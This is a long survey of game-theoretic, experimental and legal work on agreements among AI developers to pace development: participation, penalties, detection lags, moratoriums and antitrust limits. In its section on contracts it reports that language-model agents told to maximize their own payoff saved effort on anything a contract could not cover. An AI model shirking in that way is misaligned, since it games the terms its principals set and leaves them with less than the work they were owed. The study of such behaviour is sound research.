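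Wakayama and Yamato (2019), in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation*, prove a similar decline for a public good that participants can provide in any amount. They report that Dixit and Olson had found it by simulation. They also find that an efficient agreement may not be the best one to offer. In their numerical comparisons with many parties, parties were more likely to take part if each participant could choose its own contribution than if participants had to do what was best for them as a group. When the good was also valuable enough, letting participants choose gave everyone a higher expected payoff.

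Uncertainty about who will sign also changes the effect of greater harm. For three developers and a harm h above 3, the chance that each signs is 2(h − 3)/(2h − 3), which rises from 6% at a harm of 3.1 to 82% at a harm of 10. Once two developers are willing to pace by themselves, the third can free-ride, and participation collapses. It recovers as the harm grows, because each developer becomes more afraid that its own refusal will prevent any agreement. Hong and Karp reach the same conclusion for climate treaties: participation is usually low, but it can be high if the benefit of cutting emissions is large enough compared with the cost.

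*Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment on Dixit and Olson's game. Outcomes fell short of full efficiency, but by somewhat less than Dixit and Olson predicted, particularly in larger groups.

### Goods that outsiders can and cannot share

In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen study parties that choose their own actions and are free to make contracts about them. With two parties, every equilibrium of the kind the paper considers is efficient. With more than two, these equilibria can all be inefficient if participation is voluntary, because some parties stay out of the contract and benefit from what the others provide.

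A party may also refuse to join because it expects better terms later. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island without electricity. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, while a cheaper one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The families should buy the good cable together, which leaves each with a net gain of 8 if they split the cost equally.

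Suppose instead that one family refuses to contribute, waits for the other to buy a cable, and then negotiates for access. The two split the value of that access equally. The buyer gets 4 if it chose the good cable and 5 if it chose the cheap one, so it buys the cheap one. The family that waited gets 10. The total is 15 instead of 16, even though there are only two parties and they eventually make a deal.

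Waiting is worthwhile because one family's cable can replace the other's. Ellingsen and Paltseva contrast this with a beekeeper and an apple farmer, whose investments make each other more valuable, so neither has a reason to stay out of negotiations. If the owners of a shared good could permanently refuse access to latecomers, everyone in their main model would join at the start. But once the good exists, the owners can profit by selling access, so the threat to refuse it is not credible.

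AI developers in an agreement could withhold some of its benefits from outsiders, such as shared safety research or a common testing facility, but not a lower risk of accidents. When the harm is 2, outsiders cannot be excluded from the benefits, but each of the three developers still joins because the other two will not provide those benefits without it.

### A contract that needs every signature

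Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only if enough parties sign. Suppose the contract requires all three developers to sign. With a harm of 4, any developer that refused would then trigger a race and get −5 instead of 0, so each developer should sign.

But if one of them refuses anyway, the other two will want to drop the condition, because they get −4 each by pacing together and −5 each by racing. A developer that foresees this can refuse and still expect to earn 3. With a harm of 2, the remaining pair would not want to pace, so the threat is credible, but the developers don't need the clause because full participation is already an equilibrium without it.

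The two developers could make the condition credible by each depositing slightly more than 1 with a neutral institution, which would keep the money if they paced without the third. The institution would have to resist requests to waive the rule. If the third developer refused to join, even it would support a waiver, since it would get 3 if the others paced and −5 if they raced.

Real people may be more willing to carry out the threat. Okada cites an experiment by Kosfeld and colleagues in which groups of four could create an institution to provide a public good. Participants were reluctant to create one if somebody stayed out, and around 75% of the successful institutions included all four people. A company could feel similarly about a rival that profits from its restraint, but its investors might object to a costly race it could have avoided.

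### Paying a developer to join

If two developers pace and the third races, the total payoff to all three is −5, and bringing in the third raises that total by 5. The third would accept a payment of at least 3, and the other two could pay up to 8 between them without ending up worse off.

Okada studies this kind of renegotiation in a model of expanding agreements, where the first contract stays in force. In the four-player example, persuading the one refuser to contribute creates another $6. If all four players divide it equally, the refuser ends with $23.50 and the others with $13.50 each. Okada proves that if negotiations are unlikely to break off after any given round, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition on the gains from larger groups, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium where behavior depends only on who has joined and what they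 have agreed.

A payment for joining late rewards a developer for holding out. Suppose the three developers, each with a harm of 4, decide once whether to sign. If exactly two sign, they pay the third to pace, and if fewer sign, everyone races.

| Payment to the third developer | Chance that each signs at the start | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 70% | 78% |
| 4.67 (equal split of the gain) | 53% | 55% |
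| 8 | 20% | 10% |

A payment of 3 helps because it stops the third developer from racing, so the other two lose much less by signing first. A payment of 8 leaves them no better off than before and makes waiting far more attractive. Payments therefore work best if the developers can fix a low payment in advance, because once two of them have signed, the third has a strong incentive to demand more.

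### Penalties on those who stay out

A penalty on outsiders doesn't reward anyone for holding out. In the example with a harm of 4, the penalty must exceed 3 to make a developer join two others already committed to pacing. A smaller penalty can still help if each developer is unsure what the others will do. If two signatories can impose a loss of 2 on the outsider, the chance that each developer signs rises from 40% to 67%, and the chance of an agreement rises from 35% to 74%.

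Signatories have no contractual right to collect money from a developer that has not signed the agreement. They could instead restrict trade with it or cut off its access to chips, cloud computing or shared research. Some of these measures are easier to sustain than others. A boycott, for example, may cost the signatories sales and bring them nothing if the outsider refuses to give in, so they may soon abandon it.

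Restricting computing power also slows the outsider down. If the restriction halved the third developer's racing in the example, the harm to each signatory would fall from 4 to 2. The signatories would then have a reason to keep the restriction even if the third developer never joined. But the third developer would still earn 1.5 by racing at half strength, more than the 0 it would get by signing. To make it join, the signatories would have to stop its racing almost completely or impose some other loss as well.

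Developers could also use penalties on outsiders against a rival that wants to join. Two developers that control scarce chips could deny them to the third, which would increase their own gain from breaking away. A penalty is safer if it applies only to developers that have refused an open offer to join on the same terms as everyone else.

Dixit and Olson propose restoring efficiency through some form of coercion. A government could, for example, require every developer in its territory to take part. But developers elsewhere would remain free to race, so governments would face their own participation problem.

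### Proposals for AI treaties

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty between states. Training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The pause depends on the level of risk, not on how many states have signed, so this condition does not by itself give a state a reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues treat incentives as a separate subject, alongside auditing and verification.

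The training compute threshold affects how many parties need to take part. International proposals in one review set it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of calculations used in training, while the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. A higher threshold covers fewer developers, which should make full participation easier but leaves more development unregulated. As algorithms become more efficient, training a given model takes less computing power, so the parties may need to lower the threshold and bring in developers that had no part in the original agreement.

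Some proposals go further and allow training above a second threshold only in a joint international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues describe one such plan with a limit of 10²³ FLOP and another with a limit of 10²⁴. Paltseva and Ellingsen suggest a similar solution to free riding, in which a group owns an asset collectively so that no member can decide alone how to use it. If the developers jointly owned the largest computing centres, none could use them to race without the others' consent. Joint ownership would not restrain a developer that had kept enough computing power of its own.

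Computing power is also the most plausible basis for a penalty on outsiders. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", partly because a few companies dominate the supply chain. States that controlled those companies could limit chip sales to countries outside the treaty. The threat would be much weaker against a country that could make its own chips or had already bought enough to train the models it wanted.

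## Agreements among AI developers kept by detection and retaliation

A court may never penalize a developer for breaking a pacing agreement, but the developer's rivals can stop pacing too. If a race would leave the developer worse off than the agreement, the threat of a race can replace a penalty clause. The harshest version of this threat is a *grim trigger*, under which everyone paces until somebody breaches and then everyone races permanently.

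In the three-developer example where racing brings 3 and costs each rival 2, a developer that breaches alone gets 3 per period until the others respond and −1 afterwards, instead of 0 throughout. Suppose that a payoff next period is worth a fraction δ of the same payoff now, and that the others discover a breach after k periods. The breach does not pay if

3(1 − δᵏ) ≤ δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ ¾.

If δ is 0.95, the agreement survives a detection lag of five periods but not six. Inspections that shorten the lag can therefore replace part of a penalty. Retaliation doesn't require anyone to agree on a sum or collect it, although racing in response to a breach also hurts the developers that retaliate.

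### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study this threat with two AI firms that can change their speed at any moment. Their model uses these symbols:

- **aᵢ** is firm i's development speed, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and **Aᵢ** is its capability, which grows at speed aᵢ.
- **X** is a safety threshold, such as the state of safety research. It rises at a fixed speed **g** between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
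- **D** is the higher of the two capabilities minus X.
- **λ(D)** is the hazard, or the rate at which a disaster threatens to occur. It is zero when D is zero or less. Above the threshold it is positive and never falls as D grows.
- **α** is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and **β** is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Profit at any moment is e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α greater than β.
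- **r** is the discount rate, which must be greater than α − β.

A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and this is the only harm from it that the firms consider. Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk.

The results depend on the *effective hazard*, λₑ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold:

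- If λₑ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing together, and racing is an equilibrium.
- If λₑ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If λₑ is greater than (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

The lower limit comes from comparing joint pacing, worth 1/[r − g(α − β)] per unit of current profit, with a joint race, worth 1/[r − (α − β) + λₑ]. Pacing is worth more if the hazard λₑ exceeds the growth that both firms give up. The upper limit is higher because a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up growth without getting matching restraint.

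Suppose, with invented annual rates, that α is 0.6, β is 0.3, r is 0.4 and g is 0.5, and that the hazard is constant above the threshold. The limits are then 0.15 and 0.30. At a hazard of 0.20 (about an 18% chance of disaster in a year of racing), pacing is worth 4 times current annual profit and racing 3.33 times. If both firms mistakenly believed the hazard was 0.10, they would race. Faster safety research would help, because racing would then add less growth. If g rose to 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.06 and 0.12.

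Between the limits, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. In a numerical example by Fudenberg and Koh, a leader that paces until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

A grim trigger can also make pacing an equilibrium under more general profit functions. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, it does so if and only if both firms gain at least as much from pacing as from racing at every capability level they will pass through.

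### The critical detection lag

So far, each firm has seen the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm keeps a new model inside the company for a time L before deploying it. The model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after it is deployed. A firm can therefore race in secret for a time L and build up a lead of (1 − g)L. If the rival then races too, both move at full speed, so the lead remains.

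At the critical lag L*, cheating and pacing are worth the same. With a constant hazard, the payoff from cheating is a weighted average of what a cheat would get if its rival never noticed and if its rival responded immediately. At a hazard of 0.20 in the example, these payoffs are 6.67 and 3.33. The weight on the lower payoff is e^(−0.15L), so a longer lag makes cheating more attractive. The average reaches 4, the value of pacing, when L is about a year and a half. The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

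| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | None, even if detection is immediate |
| 0.16 | 14 weeks |
| 0.20 | 1.5 years |
| 0.25 | 3.8 years |
| 0.30 or more | Any lag |

Fast detection matters most when racing is only slightly worse than pacing. If the hazard is high enough, it alone deters each firm from racing, whatever the firm observes.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside organization such as METR that tracks a company's internal research. In their model, verification cannot make firms pace when the hazard is below the lower limit. It also does not rule out a race. A firm that slows down by itself does not slow the frontier, so racing remains an equilibrium for every positive lag.

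### Adding a third firm

Their results cover only two firms. The hazard depends on the most capable firm, so with three firms, a single racing firm would create all of it. The other two would get no safety from an agreement to pace, so the racing firm could not free-ride on that agreement. It could if each developer's racing added its own harm.

With a third firm, two firms can also cheat together. Suppose each firm now lowers each rival's profit at a rate of 0.15, which leaves the combined effect of a firm's rivals unchanged. At a hazard of 0.20, the critical lag for a lone cheat is still a year and a half. Two firms that race together without any other advantage would need a lag of about four years to gain, because each firm's progress also lowers the other's profit.

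But the two firms might also pool their research. If pooling raised their profits by more than 20% for as long as they raced, they would gain by leaving the agreement even if the third firm responded immediately. If it took a year to respond, a 13% increase would be enough, although no firm would leave alone.

The example at the start of this section has the same weakness. Two developers who share a bonus b get 2 + b per period until the third responds, and b − 2 afterwards. Retaliation deters them if

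δᵏ ≥ (2 + b)/4.

If b is less than 1, a single developer is harder to deter than a pair. If b is 1.5 and δ is 0.95, the longest safe lag falls from five periods to two. If b is greater than 2, the core is empty, and retaliation fails no matter how patient the developers are or how quickly they detect a breach. Verification can stop a pair from profiting before the others respond, but the developers would need another penalty to remove a gain that remains after the response.

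### Moratoriums without retaliation

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when two states would stop developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields. Each state chooses only once between a moratorium and a race, so neither can respond to a breach by the other, as if the detection lag lasted for the whole contest.

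A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control of the technology, both lose C. A winner that paused is always safe, while a winner that raced is safe with probability s. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, drawing on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

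Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. A state then prefers to pause under these conditions:

- if the rival pauses, C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1;
- if the rival races, C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

The table applies these conditions with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. It shows how large C must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for each state to pause.

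| Front-runner's chance of winning | Front-runner, if rival pauses | Laggard, if rival pauses | Front-runner, if rival races | Laggard, if rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 | 12.8 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 16.8 |

A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause, since it will probably win anyway, but makes the laggard less willing. Suppose C is 3. When the states are evenly matched, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause and races otherwise. When the front-runner has a 90% chance of winning, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races because cutting corners gives it a real chance of overtaking, so a moratorium between unequal states depends mainly on the laggard.

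Sharing the benefits of victory makes a moratorium easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold for two evenly matched states that trust each other falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments and the public increasingly perceive a high cost of losing control. Their evidence includes polls, open letters and new safety institutes, which show growing concern but don't establish whether any government puts C above these thresholds. They leave games with more states to future work, but expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

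### A fee on deals between laboratories

A deal between two laboratories can also harm people outside it even when there is no pacing agreement to break. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) considers pairs of laboratories that share computing power, data and research. Each deal makes both partners more valuable and leads them to deploy an advanced system sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

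In the model, the chance that a system is unsafe falls exponentially with the time spent on safety research. Suppose this chance is e^(−0.2τ) after τ years, and a deal brings deployment forward from 5 years to 4.8. The chance then rises from 36.8% to 38.3%. If an unsafe system would do damage worth 1,000, the deal adds 15 to the expected damage. The partners have no reason to take this into account, so cooperation that benefits both of them can make everyone less safe.

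Kapelko calls such cooperation socially negative, but higher expected damage does not establish that by itself. If the two laboratories gain 20 from the deal, the total benefit is still positive. The argument also depends on what the partners share, because joint work on safety alone could reduce the expected damage by making a given period of research more productive.

Kapelko's remedy is a neutral matchmaker that arranges deals, charges a *Pigouvian* fee equal to the harm each deal does to others, and spends the money on safety research. Laboratories use it voluntarily because it saves them the cost of finding a suitable partner, agreeing on terms and checking compliance. The fee therefore can't exceed that cost. If the harm is 15 but two laboratories can arrange their own deal for 10, they will avoid the matchmaker rather than pay the full fee. The money must also go to research that improves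 safety much more than it speeds up capabilities, or additional deals may do more harm than the fund can offset.

The same fee could help sustain a pacing agreement among three developers. As long as a pair could not avoid the fee, it would deter them from leaving just as a penalty clause that fully compensates the third developer would.

### What contracts cannot specify

Detection does not help if the contract does not define a breach. For example, an agreement might limit the computing power used in training but have no reliable way to distinguish careful safety testing from a superficial check. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for AI agents.

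Huang and colleagues divide the possible circumstances into groups. A contract can set different rules for different groups, but must apply the same rule within each one. If the best action differs between circumstances in the same group, no single rule is right for all of them. Huang and colleagues prove that self-interested agents then fall short of the highest possible total payoff under every such contract, whatever fines or rewards it contains. However, the proof assumes that in some circumstances no efficient outcome is an equilibrium under the contract. This comes close to assuming the result, so the theorem is most useful for showing where to look for losses.

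Huang and colleagues propose *prosocial* agents, which care about the total payoff as well as their own. They tested five language models in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where contracts could govern whether an agent cooperated but not how much effort it made. The table shows the average efficiency scores.

| Instruction to the agents | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
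|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| No such instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximize the group's payoff | About 100% | 100% | About 100% |

Under an enforced contract, selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but saved effort on anything the contract could not cover. When effort was not an issue, the loss under the strongest contract was much smaller and not statistically significant. Models that were not told to be selfish achieved most of the possible payoff after making a contract that nobody enforced, which complicates the conclusion that contracts are not enough.

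Real companies are unlikely to care only about the group's payoff, but they may not need to. In the three-developer example, a developer that races in secret gains 3, while the others lose a combined 4. It would hold back if it gave their losses more than 0.75 times the weight of its own payoff. For a pair with a bonus of 3, that weight must exceed 0.83 if the breach stays hidden throughout the period, but only 0.25 if the third developer responds immediately. Faster detection therefore also reduces how much the developers need to care about one another.

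Prosocial agents are vulnerable to others who do not share their values. In repeated simulations of fishing from a shared pond, Huang and colleagues found that one selfish agent could cause a collapse. They suggest that AI agents might inspect each other's code before cooperating, which would be a way to verify their motives.

### From voluntary commitments to experiments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents an earlier model in which cheating is punished by a loss of speed instead of a fine. Two developers can promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both make it. If one then cheats, either an institution or its partner slows it down, and a partner that does this also loses some speed. Developers that promised nothing can take risks without punishment.

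Han and colleagues assumed that developers tend to copy successful strategies. When unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast as safe work, taking risks was best for the group if the chance of disaster was below 33%. Between 33% and 78%, safety was better for the group, but the developers tended to become unsafe. Sanctions on all unsafe work would therefore prevent useful innovation when the risk was low. Voluntary commitments avoided this while still improving safety when the risk was higher.

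In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a related race in pairs. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100.

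A winner could lose everything, with a probability that depended on how often they had chosen Unsafe. The maximum probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either.

The clearest pattern came from later, exploratory analysis. When a player had chosen Safe and the two players were level, the odds that the player next chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as if the opponent had chosen Safe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest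 analyses. After a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead.

Players thus retaliated without any agreement requiring it, and they could see a rival's choice after a single round, but many still chose Unsafe. Retaliation may have spread risky behaviour as well as deterring it, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

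Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to races with up to five companies. Over the first five rounds of the two-player race, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

In races with three to five companies, the effect of falling behind depended on the model and on how the prompt described the company's executive. Without a description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. With descriptions from the top of a six-step risk scale, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of companies grew.

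These results are weak evidence of how a real developer would behave. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model understood the game. It recalled 97% of the rules correctly but correctly predicted how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. A model can make plausible choices in such a game even if it can't follow what is happening.

### When several parties change course together

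None of these models and experiments tests whether an agreement among three or more developers would survive if two of them left together, so they do not show whether such an agreement has a non-empty core.

With only two parties, any joint change must involve both, and it matters if both prefer something riskier than the agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, they never do, because racing together gives each state 85% of its payoff from a joint moratorium, minus the expected harm from losing control.

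Fudenberg and Koh find cases where both firms can do better than they would by pacing. If the hazard is constant, lies between their two limits and is less than α − r, the firms can take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would at the safety threshold. In the invented example, this is possible at hazards from 0.15 up to 0.20. Both firms could willingly keep such an agreement while exposing everyone else to a disaster.

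In the human experiment too, two players can do better by both taking risks than by both playing safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 10%, they expect about 61 each if both always choose Unsafe and 59 if both always choose Safe, so this version does not test whether people can keep an agreement that benefits them both. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Unsafe would expect only 27 each. Joint risk-taking also does better than joint safety in the model by Han and colleagues when disaster is unlikely.

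The theorem by Huang and colleagues allows any number of agents but uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that no single agent would gain by changing its action while the others keep theirs. Kapelko comes closest to testing a joint deviation by a pair, because two laboratories can bypass the matchmaker together, with exclusion from future deals as the deterrent. But the calculation compares one partner's saving with the loss of all its later deals, even though two laboratories that already work together could keep doing so without the matchmaker.

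In the races by Pham and colleagues, companies choose separately and in secret, so two of them cannot plan to choose Unsafe together, though the payoffs would reward a pair that did. In a nine-round race among three companies with a maximum risk of 90%, each expects about 36 if all three always choose Safe. If two of them each choose Unsafe once and the third never does, those two share the prize and expect about 49 each. A company that chose Unsafe once while the other two never did would expect about 94, so the incentive to cheat alone is even stronger than the incentive to cheat as a pair. An experiment to measure the danger from pairs would need to make cheating alone unprofitable and let two companies make a private deal.

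## Whether AI developers could enforce such a contract

A penalty clause deters a breakaway pair only if somebody can make the pair pay. Courts in the United States and England refuse to enforce some penalties even when the parties agreed to them freely. They also generally refuse to enforce contracts that break competition law, and an agreement among rivals to slow product development may break it.

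### Would a court uphold the penalty?

Contract law normally compensates the victim of a breach rather than punishing the party responsible. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law, lets the parties fix damages in advance, but the amount must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. If the amount is unreasonably large, a court will not enforce it, and the victim can claim only the loss it can prove.

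Coase's $20,000 would probably fail this test, because A loses only $1,750 per period if B and C leave, less than a tenth as much. A clause that set damages at $1,750 should be enforceable, and it would still deter B and C, who gain only $750 by leaving. The American rule therefore allows the penalty that the theory requires. In principle A would not need the clause, because ordinary damages would also be $1,750.

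The difficulty is proving a breach. An award of $1,750 deters B and C only if they think A has more than a 43% chance of proving one. If they think the chance is lower, the clause would have to set a sum larger than A's loss to deter them, and section 356 gives little support for a surcharge to make up for undetected breaches. Section 356 also makes a payment to a charity or public fund harder to defend, because the payment compensates nobody.

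English law is more willing to enforce penalties. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance of the contract. Makdessi had sold control of an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. He broke the promise, and the court upheld a term that cost him the last two instalments of the price. In a case decided alongside Makdessi's, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss. The court also presumed that well-advised parties with similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate between them.

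AI developers could argue that each has a legitimate interest in keeping the others from racing, so an English court might well enforce a payment for breach somewhat above the likely loss. They could also try to avoid the rule against penalties, which applies only to payments for a breach, by letting any developer leave for a fixed fee. But a developer racing in secret would not announce its exit and pay the fee.

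A court might also overlook part of the third developer's loss, because some of it is a higher risk of an accident that has not happened and may never happen. Suppose a court ignored half the loss. In the example with a bonus of 3, the pair would owe 1.25 and gain 1 if the third developer responded at once. If the breach stayed hidden for the whole period, the pair would owe 2.75 and gain 5. Damages would deter the pair only if the breach was discovered within the first tenth of the period.

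### The Windfall Clause as a test case

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *Windfall Clause*, under which an AI developer promises to give away part of its profits if they exceed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's total output. Like a pacing contract, the clause would matter most when the developer had the most to gain by escaping it.

If the developer breaches before it has earned a windfall, English courts can compensate the beneficiary for the loss of a chance, but not if that chance is merely speculative. The beneficiary would have to convince a judge that the company was on course to earn 1% of world output, using evidence mostly held by the company. Breaching could easily cost the developer less than paying the promised share of its profits above the threshold (say, a tenth), because it would face legal fees and an uncertain award no larger than that share.

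The contract could state that both sides regard a windfall as a realistic prospect, so that the developer could not later deny it. But the damages might then run to billions, and a court could reject the term as a penalty. A panel of experts, rather than a judge, could estimate the loss. The developer, however, would want panel members who doubted a windfall was likely, and it would know more about its own prospects than they would.

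A court can also order a party to keep its promise. English courts usually refuse if the other side gave nothing in return, if money would be an adequate remedy, or if the order would force the party to break a contract with an innocent buyer. The developer could therefore sell its most promising system to another company, which never signed the clause, in exchange for shares. It would pass these on to its own shareholders, who would keep most of the gain.

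A pacing contract has some advantages over the Windfall Clause. Each developer promises something in return for the others' promises, so the contract is not a gift. Courts are fairly willing to forbid a specific act, such as a training run above an agreed size, and a timely order would prevent the harm without anyone having to price it. But the other developers would have to learn of the run before it finished, and they would still need protection against a sale to an outsider.

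### Arbitration, escrow and fines

Developers could send disputes to arbitrators who understand AI and can hear evidence about unreleased models in private. Courts in more than 170 countries enforce arbitrators' awards under the New York Convention of 1958. The arbitrators would still apply the law chosen in the contract, including that law's rule on penalties. A court can refuse to enforce an award that conflicts with its country's public policy. In the European Union, public policy includes competition law, so courts there can refuse to enforce an award based on a contract that breaks it.

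If a neutral party held deposits in escrow, a developer that breached would have to sue to get its money back, although a court might order the return of an excessive deposit. The deposit of slightly more than 3 in the three-developer example looks defensible, because the other two would lose 4 between them from a hidden breach, which is more than they would recover if they received the deposit. The contract would need to specify exactly what evidence would release the money, such as a certificate from a named auditor.

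The contract rule on penalties does not apply to government fines. A fine can reflect harm to the public and the chance that a breach goes unnoticed, and it can apply to developers that did not sign the contract. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to the Anthropic chief executive's proposals, quotes his argument that regulation is the most effective way to pace development because it also covers unwilling companies.

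Existing fines punish conduct other than breach of such a contract. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers of general-purpose models, but it sets no common pace. Tam, in *United States*, describes a patchwork of American state laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none has become law.

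California's law allows the state to fine a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, so a promise to pause could have some legal force if the developer included it there. But the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a leading company, and the developer can amend the framework.

### When competition law forbids the agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts in restraint of trade. For most agreements, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harms. They usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning without examining their effects.

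*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this distinction to four ways of pausing development that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| How developers pause when a model shows dangerous capabilities | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| All sign a contract to pause | Considerable, and possibly illegal *per se* |
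| Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests by an independent auditor would help |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

The private arrangement with the lowest legal risk also does the least to prevent a race. If developers add mutual promises and a penalty to make it more stable, they create the kind of contract the Sherman Act may prohibit. A safety motive may not make the contract legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, unsafe work.

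An unlawful agreement is also easier to betray. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit competition over technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Similarly, the first developer to report a secret pacing agreement might escape punishment while its rivals paid fines. The law would then reward developers for leaving the agreement, even though the agreement needs a penalty for leaving in order to be stable.

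Two developers that leave to pool their research could be in a safer legal position than three that agree to pace their development. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, for ventures that notify the government. Felstead thinks the Act may not cover a development pause, because it excludes output restrictions.

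The government's former guidelines on collaboration, which it withdrew in December 2024, could also have favored a deal between two developers over a deal among all of them. They presumed that a research collaboration was lawful if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. If six developers were close substitutes for one another, a deal between two would leave four such efforts, while a deal among all six would leave none. Antitrust authorities could still challenge a merger of two leading developers.

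The law's treatment of each deal affects the outcome for the three developers with a bonus of 3.

| Deals that the law permits | What can happen | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | All race separately | −3 |
| Only a pair's pooling deal | A pair pools its resources and the third races | −1.5 |
| Only three-way pacing | A stable agreement exists | 0 |
| Both | Pacing is efficient, but no division is stable | 0 if all three pace, −1.5 if a pair leaves |

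If courts treat pacing as an output restriction and pooling as a research venture, the second row describes the developers' situation. Legalizing the three-way agreement would make efficient pacing possible but not stable, because a pair could still leave. The third row would apply only if the law also prevented pairs from pooling their resources to race.

### Which kinds of cooperation are safe?

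Felstead expects most safety collaboration to survive a legal challenge. This includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents and jointly building models for safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models. The legal risk rises if developers exchange release dates, pricing plans or other commercially sensitive information.

El Financiero's *Cuando la seguridad en IA se convierte en un problema de competencia* (2026) separates work that reduces risk, such as sharing threat warnings and evaluation methods, from agreements that reduce rivalry, such as caps on computing power, moratoriums and coordinated delays. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly suggests that a promise to invest jointly in safety looks much better to a court if each company sets its own timetable, though this leaves every company free to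 race.

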